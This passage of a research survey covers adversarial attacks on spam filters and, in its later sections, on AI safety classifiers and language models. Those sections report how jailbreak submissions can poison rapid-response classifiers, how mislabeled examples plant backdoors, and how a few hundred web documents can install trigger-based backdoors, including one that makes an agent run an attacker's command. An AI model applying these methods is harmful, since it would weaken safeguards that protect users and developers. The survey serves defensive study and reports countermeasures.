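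The medians exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and the 28% against the other filter in which the attacker never found a pair of messages to start from. The slowest successful run took about 6.5 million queries. But Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer who knew the domain could succeed with far fewer queries.

### When the same attack fails on another filter

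An attack that defeats one spam filter may fail against another. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu padded one short advertisement for a spyware remover with randomly chosen common English words, making 1,000 variants for each of several amounts of padding. They tested the variants on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, trained on the same 6,000 messages. With 50 added words, SpamBayes classified 984 of the 1,000 variants as "unsure". With 100, it classified 943 as legitimate. CRM114 let none through, even with 400 added words. The padding raised its spam scores, perhaps because the filter had learned to treat certain sequences of words as suspicious.

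Wittel and Wu then trained SpamBayes on the original advertisement without the added words. This barely helped. Of the 1,000 variants with 100 added words, 735 still passed the filter, and all 1,000 variants with 200 added words passed.

A test built on one message is weak evidence of how vulnerable SpamBayes was in use. Graham-Cumming (2006) reported in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that critics also objected to how little header information the message had, since most such filters rely on it. The contrast with CRM114 still matters because attackers have more work to do if they must find a new attack for each filter, as they may have to.

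Later filters use neural networks, which can take account of word order and context, but attackers can still evade them. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, attacked six of these filters. On a collection that included the mail of Enron employees, one filter's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 55.4% when the researchers replaced the words most typical of spam with a meaningless token. But removing those words would also ruin most sales pitches. Substituting synonyms, which keep the message readable, reduced accuracy only to 96.3%.

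Language models can reword a whole message while keeping its purpose. *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to reword 600 phishing emails and tested filters on these together with 600 legitimate messages. Rewording lowered Gmail's accuracy from 96.8% to 88.0% and a naive Bayes filter's from 93.8% to 81.4%. These losses are much smaller than those in the good word experiments, but the rewording didn't require the attacker to send test messages.

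### A filter built to expect the attack

One way to counter evasion is to design the filter around the attack. Dalvi and colleagues did this by modelling spam filtering as a game between spammer and filter. They tested their filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the undisguised spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93. The adversary-aware filter did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, but the ordinary filter missed 408.

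This improvement did not increase false positives. The ordinary filter blocked one or two legitimate messages, depending on the penalty, while the adversary-aware filter blocked one in the synonym test at the lowest penalty and none otherwise. The adversary-aware filter clears some borderline messages that show no sign of disguise, because it assumes that spammers disguise their mail.

The test favoured the defender, because the simulated spammer used exactly the disguise the filter was designed to undo. Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that a spammer would know everything about the original filter but nothing about the adjustment.

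### Retraining on attacked messages

Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective response among those they considered. They disguised the spam in half of their test set, added those 5,000 messages to the training data with extra weight, and tested the retrained filters on the other half. Before retraining, the attacks had reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining, both filters blocked between 0.15% less and 1.4% more spam than they had before any attack.

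Lowd and Meek fixed false positives at 10%, so retraining could only have reduced accuracy by making the filters miss more spam, and it had almost no such effect. However, few people would use an email service that blocked a tenth of their legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek also briefly tried a limit of 5%, which made the filters easier to fool, but they reported no retraining results for that setting.

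The retrained filters were also tested on the same word lists that had produced their new training examples. Retraining made an old list nearly worthless, but the experiment did not measure how hard it would be to find a new list. If a new search took as many test messages as before, a spammer would need another 3,000 to 4,000 each time the provider retrained. Lowd and Meek assumed, and said they hoped, that providers could retrain faster than spammers could search.

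Afane and colleagues found that retraining also helps against rewording by language models. Adding reworded messages to the training data raised three simple filters' accuracy on reworded phishing by about 10% to 13%. As in the earlier work, the new training examples closely resembled the attack, because language models had produced both.

### Judging the parts of a message separately

In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) looked for a defence that would work without constant retraining. Their most successful filter sorts a message's words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and neutral ones, then scores each group as if it were a separate message. If any group looks like spam, the filter blocks the whole message. Legitimate-looking words that a spammer adds end up in the legitimate group, where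 they cannot offset spam words such as "mortgage".

The researchers sorted 36,674 messages by date into 11 batches, training on each batch and testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half the spam in each test batch. They set every filter so that 90% of what it blocked was spam, and compared how much spam each one caught. Logistic regression in the table is the same method as Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter.

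| Filter | Spam caught, no attack | Spam caught, 500 words added |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Message cut into top and bottom halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Words sorted by type | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Naive Bayes scored no higher than 50%, the score a filter would get by catching only the half of the spam that had not been disguised with added words.

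Sorting words by type made the filter worse on ordinary mail. It missed 3.7% of undisguised spam, while logistic regression missed 1.4% at the same precision. A provider would have to lower the filter's threshold and block more legitimate messages to catch as much spam as logistic regression. The filter gave a random legitimate message a higher spam score than a random spam message 5.4% of the time, compared with 1.9% for logistic regression.

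Attackers could adapt to these filters too. Scattering good words throughout the message, instead of adding them at the end, reduced the share of spam caught by the top-and-bottom filter from 67.3% to 50.6%, but did not affect the filter that sorts words by type. When Jorgensen and colleagues gave the attacker the training data and the full list of words that second filter used, the filter caught only 74% of spam, and 23% of the messages it blocked were legitimate. They considered all the filters they tested to be defeated under those conditions, although they thought no real spammer would have so much information.

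They also tried retraining the filters. Adding 10 good words to half of the training spam made logistic regression catch 32% more spam under the heaviest attack, but the filter that sorts words by type caught 5.5% less. With 30 or more words, the attack began to backfire because the filters had learned to treat the good words as signs of spam. This retraining works only while spammers keep using the same words.

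### Budgets, personal filters and repeated rounds

None of the simulated attackers had to make a profit. Lowd and Meek counted test messages, but their experiments didn't include an email provider that could close an account for sending thousands of nearly identical emails. They also gave every changed word equal weight, and nobody measured how many customers a spammer would lose by adding 100 irrelevant words to his pitch.

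The Hotmail experiments used one filter for everyone, because individual users had labeled too few messages to train their own. With a shared filter, a spammer can use what he learns from one test account against every user. Personal filters would make him do more work for each recipient. Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian spam filtering, argued in 2002 that the best good words are the names of a recipient's friends and the terms he uses at work, which a spammer cannot guess. Graham-Cumming found good words for a single user's filter only after sending that user 10,000 messages. He also needed a hidden image in each message to learn which ones had arrived, so blocking remote images was enough to stop him.

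Most of these studies also end after one attack and one response from the filter. Dalvi and colleagues continued their game for more rounds, and it never settled. Words that the spammer overused in one round looked like signs of spam in the next, so he dropped them. They then looked legitimate again, and he went back to using them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

More recent simulations suggest that a defender can gain from repeated rounds of attack and retraining. In *EvoMail* (2025), ten simulated rounds raised a spam filter's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of spam caught, from 0.78 to nearly 0.89. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) tested detectors of online influence campaigns by freezing each one and training new attackers against it. A detector trained once missed up to 81% of the new attacks.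 One trained over many rounds against varied attackers missed at most 23%, while one that had faced only one kind of attacker in training missed up to 64%.

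## Experiments and field evidence on poisoned training data

Retraining helps a filter only if it learns the right patterns from the new data, and spammers write much of that data. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, described how a spammer could exploit this by scattering a chosen word through his spam until users' filters treated it as a sign of spam. This would work poorly for a word that already appears often in a user's legitimate mail, but it might work well for one about to become common, such as "Fahrenheit" just before Michael Moore released "Fahrenheit 9/11".

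### The 2006 dispute

In 2006, vendors disagreed about whether poisoning worked. Graham-Cumming collected their claims and noticed that each vendor's claim favored its own product. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters were not Bayesian, said that poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that the tricks had little or no effect, although spammers used them very often.

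People also used the word "poisoning" for evasion, which caused part of the confusion. The padding that Process Software saw may have been only evasion. Padding poisons a filter only when the filter trains on the padded message and learns to treat the innocent words as signs of spam, so the padding did not show that spammers were trying to poison filters.

There was some experimental evidence that poisoned training data harmed filters. Graham-Cumming described a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam that a filter trained on. The filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, because it blocked more legitimate mail. The researchers suggested treating common words as neutral.

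Graham-Cumming also tried to poison a filter into letting spam through. He sent it spam containing made-up words, which made every real spam word look rarer. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 for each one. The attack depended on the filter retraining itself on its own classifications, and deleting rarely seen words would have stopped it. He concluded that poisoning was real, but either impractical or easy to defeat. Five months later, Guillion and Graham-Cumming published an article in Virus Bulletin's *Spam Bulletin* (2006) on "blinding" POPFile, Graham-Cumming's own filter, with a single-word attack.

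### Disabling SpamBayes with 101 messages

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found an attack that needed far fewer messages. It targeted SpamBayes, which had more than 700,000 downloads and was one of the filters Wittel and Wu had tested. SpamBayes sorts mail into legitimate, spam and "unsure".

Nelson and colleagues considered an organisation that regularly retrains one filter on everybody's mail. They assumed that an attacker could send messages that end up in the training data, which they called the *contamination assumption*. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the attack messages always entered the training data as spam. Careful labelling would not have helped, because these messages really were spam.

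In the *dictionary attack*, each message contains tens of thousands of words. Training on it makes all of those words look more typical of spam. Before some smoothing for rare words, SpamBayes scores a word $w$ as

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w/S}{s_w/S + h_w/H}$$

where $s_w$ of the $S$ spam messages in the training data contain the word, as do $h_w$ of the $H$ legitimate ones.

Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages. The word "thanks" appears in 1,000 of the legitimate messages and 100 of the spam, and "plumbing" appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and 2 of the spam. Both words score 0.09, which suggests legitimate mail. The attacker then sends 101 messages containing both words, and the filter trains on them as spam. The score of "thanks" rises only to 0.16, but the score of "plumbing" rises to 0.83, which suggests spam. Most words are rare,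 so a few messages can do a lot of damage.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a training set of 10,000 messages. One version used 98,568 words from a spell-checker's dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most common words in posts to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, which included slang and misspellings. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Most users would then be better off turning the filter off, which can benefit the spammer because they would see all of the spammer's messages.

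The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. With 204 attack messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so each attack message was roughly 300 times as long as an average original message. Even with 101 messages, the attacker supplied about three-quarters of the words in the training data. A limit on message length would have caught this version, though Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adjust to such checks.

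Their *focused attack*, which is harder to spot, aims to make the filter block one particular message that the victim is expecting. For example, a contractor might send spam full of the names of a rival's company, products and employees, so that the rival's bid never reaches the inbox. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 legitimate messages, using a filter trained on 5,000 others. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target changed the filter's classification 60% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The attack could succeed even when the attacker missed many words, because the scores of missed words fell only slightly, while the scores of guessed words usually rose a lot.

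### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues' most successful defence was *Reject On Negative Impact*, or RONI, which measures how much damage a message would do to the filter before the filter is trained on it. RONI trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and compares the two versions' mistakes on 50 others. It repeats this with five random samples and rejects the new message if the average damage is too great.

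Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages that the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. Any cut-off between these values separates the two groups. In a test on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven kinds of dictionary attack, RONI rejected every attack message and no ordinary spam. The test did not include attackers who were trying to evade RONI. An attacker who knew about it might send more messages with fewer words in each, so that no single message did enough damage to be rejected.

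RONI could not distinguish focused attacks from ordinary spam. It measures harm to the filtering of mail that the organisation already has, but a focused attack aims to block a message that has not arrived yet. If none of the 50 test messages mentions the rival's products, the filter can learn to block those names without making any more mistakes on the test.

The researchers also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after each round of training. If an attack raises the scores of all mail, higher thresholds might still separate spam from the rest. The change kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail, the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", which would have left users to sort it themselves.

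### False reports at Gmail

Gmail users, including attackers, can tell the filter that a message is not spam, which Nelson and colleagues' attacker could not do. Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

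So at least some spammers did consider poisoning worth trying against a filter that protected a very large number of inboxes. How well it worked is less clear, because Bursztein did not say how many accounts they used or how much extra spam got through. He recommended three countermeasures:

- **Limit each user's influence.** The provider can cap the number of training examples per user, or give each further report less weight.
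- **Compare the new filter with the old one.** Running both on the same traffic before release shows how much the verdicts have changed.
- **Keep a fixed test set.** The new filter must correctly classify a chosen collection of attacks and normal messages before the provider releases it.

The cap raises the attacker's costs. If each account had been reporting 1,000 messages and the provider counts only 10, a spammer needs 100 times as many accounts to have the same influence. He may buy them, though. Bursztein noted that limits on how often attackers could test a filter had helped to create a market in fake accounts.

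The other two checks should catch something like the dictionary attack, which changes the verdict on a large share of mail. They are less likely to catch a focused attack, for the same reason that RONI misses it. A fixed test set contains only what the defender thought of in advance, and a few changed verdicts are easy to overlook among the normal changes between two versions.

Attackers also use false reports to harm other people. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the rating of CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores. Bursztein also found a black-market post about using Google's systems against a competitor. He advised providers never to let user reports trigger a penalty directly, and not to assume that whoever benefits from an abuse is behind it, since attackers sometimes buy fake likes for an innocent person's photo to get that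 person punished.

### Safety classifiers that learn from jailbreaks

Anthropic trains its classifiers largely on synthetic examples, but outsiders can still influence the training data because its safeguards use a method called *rapid response*. When the developer finds a jailbreak that got past the classifier, a language model writes variations on it, and the developer retrains the classifier on those. An outsider who wants to add to the training data can therefore submit a jailbreak for the developer to find.

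Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, tested what such an attacker could achieve. They used Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the classifier and Google's Gemini models to write the variations, and did not attack Anthropic's own system. As in the SpamBayes experiments, the attacker could only add examples to the harmful class. The attacker controlled 18 jailbreaks, and their variations made up at most 1% of the 6,000 training examples.

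This was enough to make the classifier block entire categories of harmless questions. When the attack targeted multiple-choice questions, the classifier blocked all the harmless ones. When it targeted professional law, the classifier blocked 98% of harmless questions on that subject. Across five target subjects, it blocked an average of 77.8% of harmless questions, compared with 4.7% for other subjects. An unpoisoned classifier blocked almost no harmless questions. Developers are less likely to notice an attack on a narrower target, because it barely changes the overall false positive rate.

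The attacker could also make the classifier miss harmful requests, even though he could not label anything as harmless. He did this by planting a *backdoor*, a hidden flaw that appears only when the input contains a trigger he chose. With one harmless theme as the trigger, the poisoned classifier missed 96% of a set of harmful requests. With another theme it missed 87%, compared with 6% for an unpoisoned classifier. The second trigger was less effective on requests that already used a jailbreak, of which the poisoned classifier missed 55%.

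Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a language model screened each caught jailbreak before anyone trained on it. The model missed 10.3% of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that rate, an attacker who needed 18 poisoned jailbreaks to get through would have to submit about 175, and the many that failed might alert the developer. For the second defence, they wrote the variations with a model that Meta had hardened against instructions hidden in its input. This reduced the false positive rate on professional law from 98% to zero.

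That result may be too optimistic, because the attack used fixed templates that the researchers did not adapt to the hardened model. They also thought a specialised model would probably write less useful variations than a leading general one. If so, a developer would gain protection against poisoning but lose some of the ability to generalise from a few new jailbreaks, which is the purpose of rapid response.

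### When the attacker can edit the labels

Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, studied an insider who can directly add harmful examples labeled as harmless to a classifier's training data. In their experiments with a classifier that detects requests about biological harm, about 32 poisoned examples reliably installed a backdoor, whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000.

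They repeated the test with a classifier trained on Anthropic's internal data. With 32 poisoned examples, the trigger got 67 of 100 harmful inputs past the classifier, and with 128 it got all 100 through. They trained only one classifier for each number of poisoned examples, so the results are approximate.

Developers test classifiers by asking people to break them, but testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger are unlikely to find it. They might still notice if the backdoor made the classifier weaker in general. This happened in some of the experiments, but other changes to the training data often prevented it, and the classifiers trained on Anthropic's data lost little or no robustness to ordinary jailbreaks. Bowers and colleagues measured robustness with fixed sets of attacks, and live testers who adapt might notice more. Bowers and colleagues recommend restricting who can edit the training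 data, but this would not stop an outsider from poisoning it through rapid response.

### Poisoned documents in pretraining data

An outsider can also try to poison the language model itself by publishing text that a developer may later collect for pretraining. Earlier experiments assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is far more text than most attackers could plant.

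Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice as many. The researchers added to each model's training data 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

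At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, but the extra text did not dilute the attack, possibly because larger models learn more from each example.

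Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, showed the same pattern. The team taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They also fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when given a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data.

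The pretraining result does not show that 250 documents can poison any model. The behaviour tested was producing gibberish, which is easy to teach and does limited harm. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none of the 72 models received the safety training that a commercial model gets. Anthropic also argued in its summary of the study that the attacker's main problem had always been getting chosen text into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer.

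### Backdoors that survive later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the training that follows pretraining. Their backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's program when it saw a trigger. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. To turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer, they then trained it on example answers, preferences between answers, and automatically scored tasks, all of them clean.

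With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Counting one success in 32 tries gives higher rates than testing each prompt once, but Hu and colleagues argue that it suits an agent with many users, because the attacker needs only one success.

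Standard ability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command.

This attack needed far more than 250 documents. The researchers also tried poisoning 0.0005% of the data, which took 2,500 documents, so the main experiments must have used around 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The researchers did not test the more effective trigger at such low poisoning rates, so the minimum for a useful attack remains unknown. The 1.4% result still matters because success rose with model size in the main experiments, and commercial models are much larger than 4 billion parameters.

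The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data had lasting effects for three of four goals: producing gibberish, changing the model's stated beliefs and revealing its instructions. The fourth, a backdoor for jailbreaking, survived less well, perhaps because safety training directly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and so overwrites that backdoor more effectively.

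### Poisoned preferences

Language models also learn from people's choices between possible answers. A separate *reward model* learns to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a small set of poisoned examples can make the reward model score answers wrongly when a trigger phrase is present, and the language model then learns the flaw. The *TrojAI Final Report* compares the trigger to a universal version of "sudo", the command that gives a computer user administrator powers.

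A developer's exposure depends on who provides the ratings. If they come from ordinary users, an attacker needs only accounts, as at Gmail, and the developer can use the same caps Gmail does. If they come from contractors, the attacker has to get hired or recruit someone who already works there. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the public web.

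### Exposure, detection and repair

The number of poisoned examples alone is not enough to rank the targets, because the experiments differ too much in their goals. The attacker's access matters as much as the number of examples.

| Target | Access the attacker needs | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes | Send email | 101 very long messages | 36% of legitimate mail misclassified |
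| Llama Guard 4 with rapid response | Submit jailbreaks that the developer catches | 18 jailbreaks | Up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless question blocked |
| Biology classifier | Edit the training data | About 32 | Trigger gets nearly all harmful requests through |
| Language models up to 13 billion parameters | Publish text that the developer collects | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger |
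| Agent with 4 billion parameters | Publish text that the developer collects | About 500,000 documents | Attacker's command on 92.7% of prompts, within 32 tries |

An outsider who wants quick results can more easily target a classifier that learns from recent attacks than a model trained on web pages. He can submit his jailbreaks now and test the classifier after its next update. Someone who plants web pages has to wait for a developer to collect them and then train and release a model, without knowing whether the training data included the pages.

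Many more people can contribute to pretraining data, however. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open collection of training text. That is more than the 0.1% in the agent experiments.

How soon people notice poisoned training data depends mostly on what the attacker wants. If a filter starts blocking a third of legitimate mail, users will complain within hours. The victim of a focused attack, which aims to block a particular message, may never learn that the message was missing. Backdoors can stay hidden in both classifiers and language models because ordinary tests do not include the trigger.

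A separate classifier's clearest advantage is that it is easier to repair than a language model. A developer who finds that a classifier has been poisoned can restore an earlier version immediately, but this removes protection against any jailbreaks it has been trained to catch since then. The developer can then remove the suspect examples and retrain. Retraining took about an hour for the early spam filters, and for a modern classifier it is far cheaper than pretraining a large model. If a language model's pretraining data was poisoned, starting again means repeating the most expensive part of its development.

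Training the poisoned model further is cheaper, but the evidence that it removes backdoors is mixed. In a small follow-up test, Souly and colleagues used 100 corrective examples to reduce the success rate of the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. Those examples showed the model answering German questions in English, so the researchers had to know what the backdoor did. Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived three stages of clean training that did not target them. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through safety training.

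Testing each example, as RONI does, is also infeasible for pretraining. SpamBayes is a tiny filter that can be retrained a few times for each message, but a language model would need a new pretraining run for each document. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, using classifiers among other safeguards. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue the attacker's command, and a separate filter can block that command even if nobody has found the poisoned documents.

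## How deployed spam filters fared over two decades

Spammers and deployed email filters have adapted to each other for more than 20 years, and researchers have measured parts of this process.

The first papers on Bayesian spam filters appeared in 1998, but the filters were not yet good enough for everyday use. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* reports that the better of two early designs caught 92% of spam and blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail. In August 2002, Graham reported in *A Plan for Spam* that his own filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. He had trained and tested it on his own mail, where a word like "Lisp", a programming language, almost guaranteed that a message was legitimate, but a provider with millions of users has no such word to rely on.

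Spam filters improved, but spammers kept sending spam. Graham had predicted that if filters became good enough, spam would become unprofitable and spammers would stop sending it.

### The first tricks

Early spam was easy to recognise. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, recalled subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which simple rules could catch. When filters began scanning message bodies for phrases, spammers put punctuation inside words or split them with invisible formatting code, so that a phrase such as "click here" looked normal to a reader but reached the filter in fragments.

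These disguises worked against lists of forbidden phrases but often backfired against filters that learned from examples. In *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003), the word "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" one of 0.9998. That is a change from odds of about 65 to 1 to odds of about 5,000 to 1, because hardly anyone misspells the word that way in legitimate mail. (The difference would be smaller for most people. Graham wrote about spam, so his legitimate mail often mentioned Viagra.)

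The spam that still got past Graham's filter was mostly a line of neutral text with a link. The sales pitch had moved to a website, which he took as a sign that filters were winning, since every extra click loses customers. He thought spammers could get past filters by rewriting whole messages in less suspicious language, but that their software could not do this without AI.

Spammers combined more tricks as filters spread. Apache's notes on a 2004 talk by Geoff Hulten of Microsoft record that spam sent to Hotmail users contained an average of 1.33 evasion tricks per message in 2003 and 1.73 a year later. Some tricks disappeared quickly. In 2003, 5% of spam sent to Hotmail replaced ordinary letters with their numeric codes, and by 2004 practically none did. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so the disguise made a message easier to identify as spam. Splitting words with invisible code can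 take many forms, some hard to detect, and the share of spam using this trick grew from 7% to 15% over the same period.

### How long the tricks lasted

Spam sometimes changes for reasons other than filters. Fawcett tracked words in one collection through 2002 and found that "Nigeria" and "beneficiary" surged in a single week, along with a fraud that promised a share of a Nigerian bank account. A wave of spam in April 2003 advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, but it soon faded. A study of evasion therefore has to track how messages are built as well as their subjects.

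Pu and Webb studied spam in 2006 using SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that checks each message for hundreds of signs of spam. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages collected in South Africa between 2003 and 2007. Both studies sorted the signs by what happened to them over time.

| What happened to the sign | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
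|---|---|---|
| Died out | 48% | 51% |
| Persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Rose and fell irregularly | 39% | 18% |

The agreement that about half the signs died out is weaker than it looks. Pu and Webb had not published their exact method, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, which also counted signs as having died out if they were rare or absent throughout. Irwin and Friedman had only about 3,400 messages a month, so a sign could be missing from the final month by chance, and it then could not count as persistent.

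In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of SpamAssassin from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The new rules in each release matched the most spam from around the time it came out, and nearly always matched less of the later spam. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

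Some signs became more common after SpamAssassin began to check for them.

| Sign of spam | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message number | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name built from its numeric address | 2% | 9% |

Five of the ten growing signs that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself. By then most spam came from *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers that one operator controls. A spammer can correct a date by changing a line in his software, but he cannot easily give thousands of hijacked home computers names that look legitimate. A sign may therefore persist because it is hard to remove, even if it helps filters catch the message.

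The dates do not always show that a filter drove out a trick. The use of formatting code to disguise words began to decline at the end of 2003. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to filters, and Guerra and colleagues considered their own data consistent with this. But SpamAssassin's rules against the trick first appeared in the June 2004 release, so they cannot have started the decline, though other filters may have caught the trick earlier.

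SpamAssassin's text rules could also be slow to catch up. One type of spam, which made up 36% of the archive, became common around 2004. The release from June of that year caught 2% of it, and the next release, a year later, caught 22%. Only the January 2007 release caught practically all of it. Guerra and colleagues had switched off the checks that needed outside information, such as lists of known spam senders, so users would have had more protection than in this test.

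Old types of spam also persisted. In 2010, about a fifth of spam was still of a type that every release caught fairly well. The newest release worked best on 60% of that year's messages, but older releases did better on the rest. Guerra and colleagues concluded that filters face many spammers at different stages of development, and that a filter updated only for the latest tricks may let old ones through again. They suggested combining old and new filters.

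### Filters made from captured spam software

A faster response requires seeing new spam before most recipients do. In *Botnet Judo*, Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) ran captured botnet software in a controlled environment and collected the spam it tried to send.

Judo exploited the way botnets vary their messages. The operator sends each hijacked computer a template with some fixed text and some gaps. The computer fills the gaps with random characters or phrases from a list, so no two messages are quite alike. Judo compared captured messages to identify the text they shared and what belonged in each gap, then generated a pattern that matched anything the template could produce. If a list seemed incomplete, the pattern allowed any characters in that gap, and Judo updated the pattern as more messages arrived.

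In the most realistic test, the researchers built patterns from one infected computer's spam and tried them on spam from other computers in the same botnet. The table shows the share of spam missed, including messages that arrived before a pattern was ready.

| Botnet | 50 messages collected per pattern | 100 messages | 500 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xarvester | 0.07% | 0.13% | 1.00% |
| Mega-D | 0.09% | 0.13% | 0.92% |
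| Gheg | 0.88% | 1.13% | 3.56% |
| Rustock | 0.99% | 1.03% | 1.49% |

Collecting more messages can make a pattern more accurate, but here it increased the amount of spam missed, because spam got through during the wait. Infected computers in two of these botnets each sent 118 and 194 messages a minute, respectively, so a single computer supplied 100 messages in less than a minute. The patterns matched none of more than a million legitimate messages, but they were too specific to work against any other botnet.

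A commercial filter on the researchers' university network caught all the test spam from some botnets but only 7.5% of Gheg's. Gheg's messages advertised medicines in German and hid their links behind google.com, which has a good reputation. Judo's patterns missed only about 1% of Gheg's spam, so the commercial filter failed because it lacked current information about the botnet, not because the messages were hard to describe.

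Judo needed more examples for short messages with no link. In a separate test on stock-market spam, 100 messages produced a usable pattern for only 55% of templates, while 1,000 did so for 99.8%.

Michael O'Reirdan, chairman of an industry group against email abuse, objected in Boing Boing's *Fighting spam with captured botnet hosts* (2010) that botnets had grown so large that even a one-minute delay in filtering would be "long enough for a very substantial spam campaign". But campaigns could be very long. Pitsillidis and colleagues cite one from 2008 that sent almost 350 million messages from nine templates, so a filter that missed the first minute could still have stopped most of it.

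More seriously, spammers could adapt to Judo itself. Pitsillidis and colleagues thought an operator could easily give each hijacked computer a template with unique features, so that patterns learned from one computer's spam would not match another's. They left this problem to future work and expected Judo to be useful for "at least a modest period of time".

### Facebook's cycle of attack and response

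Facebook's engineers also designed their defences around speed. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, described a system that checked every action on the site, about 25 billion a day, for spam, phishing and fake accounts. They divided the contest with attackers into four phases:

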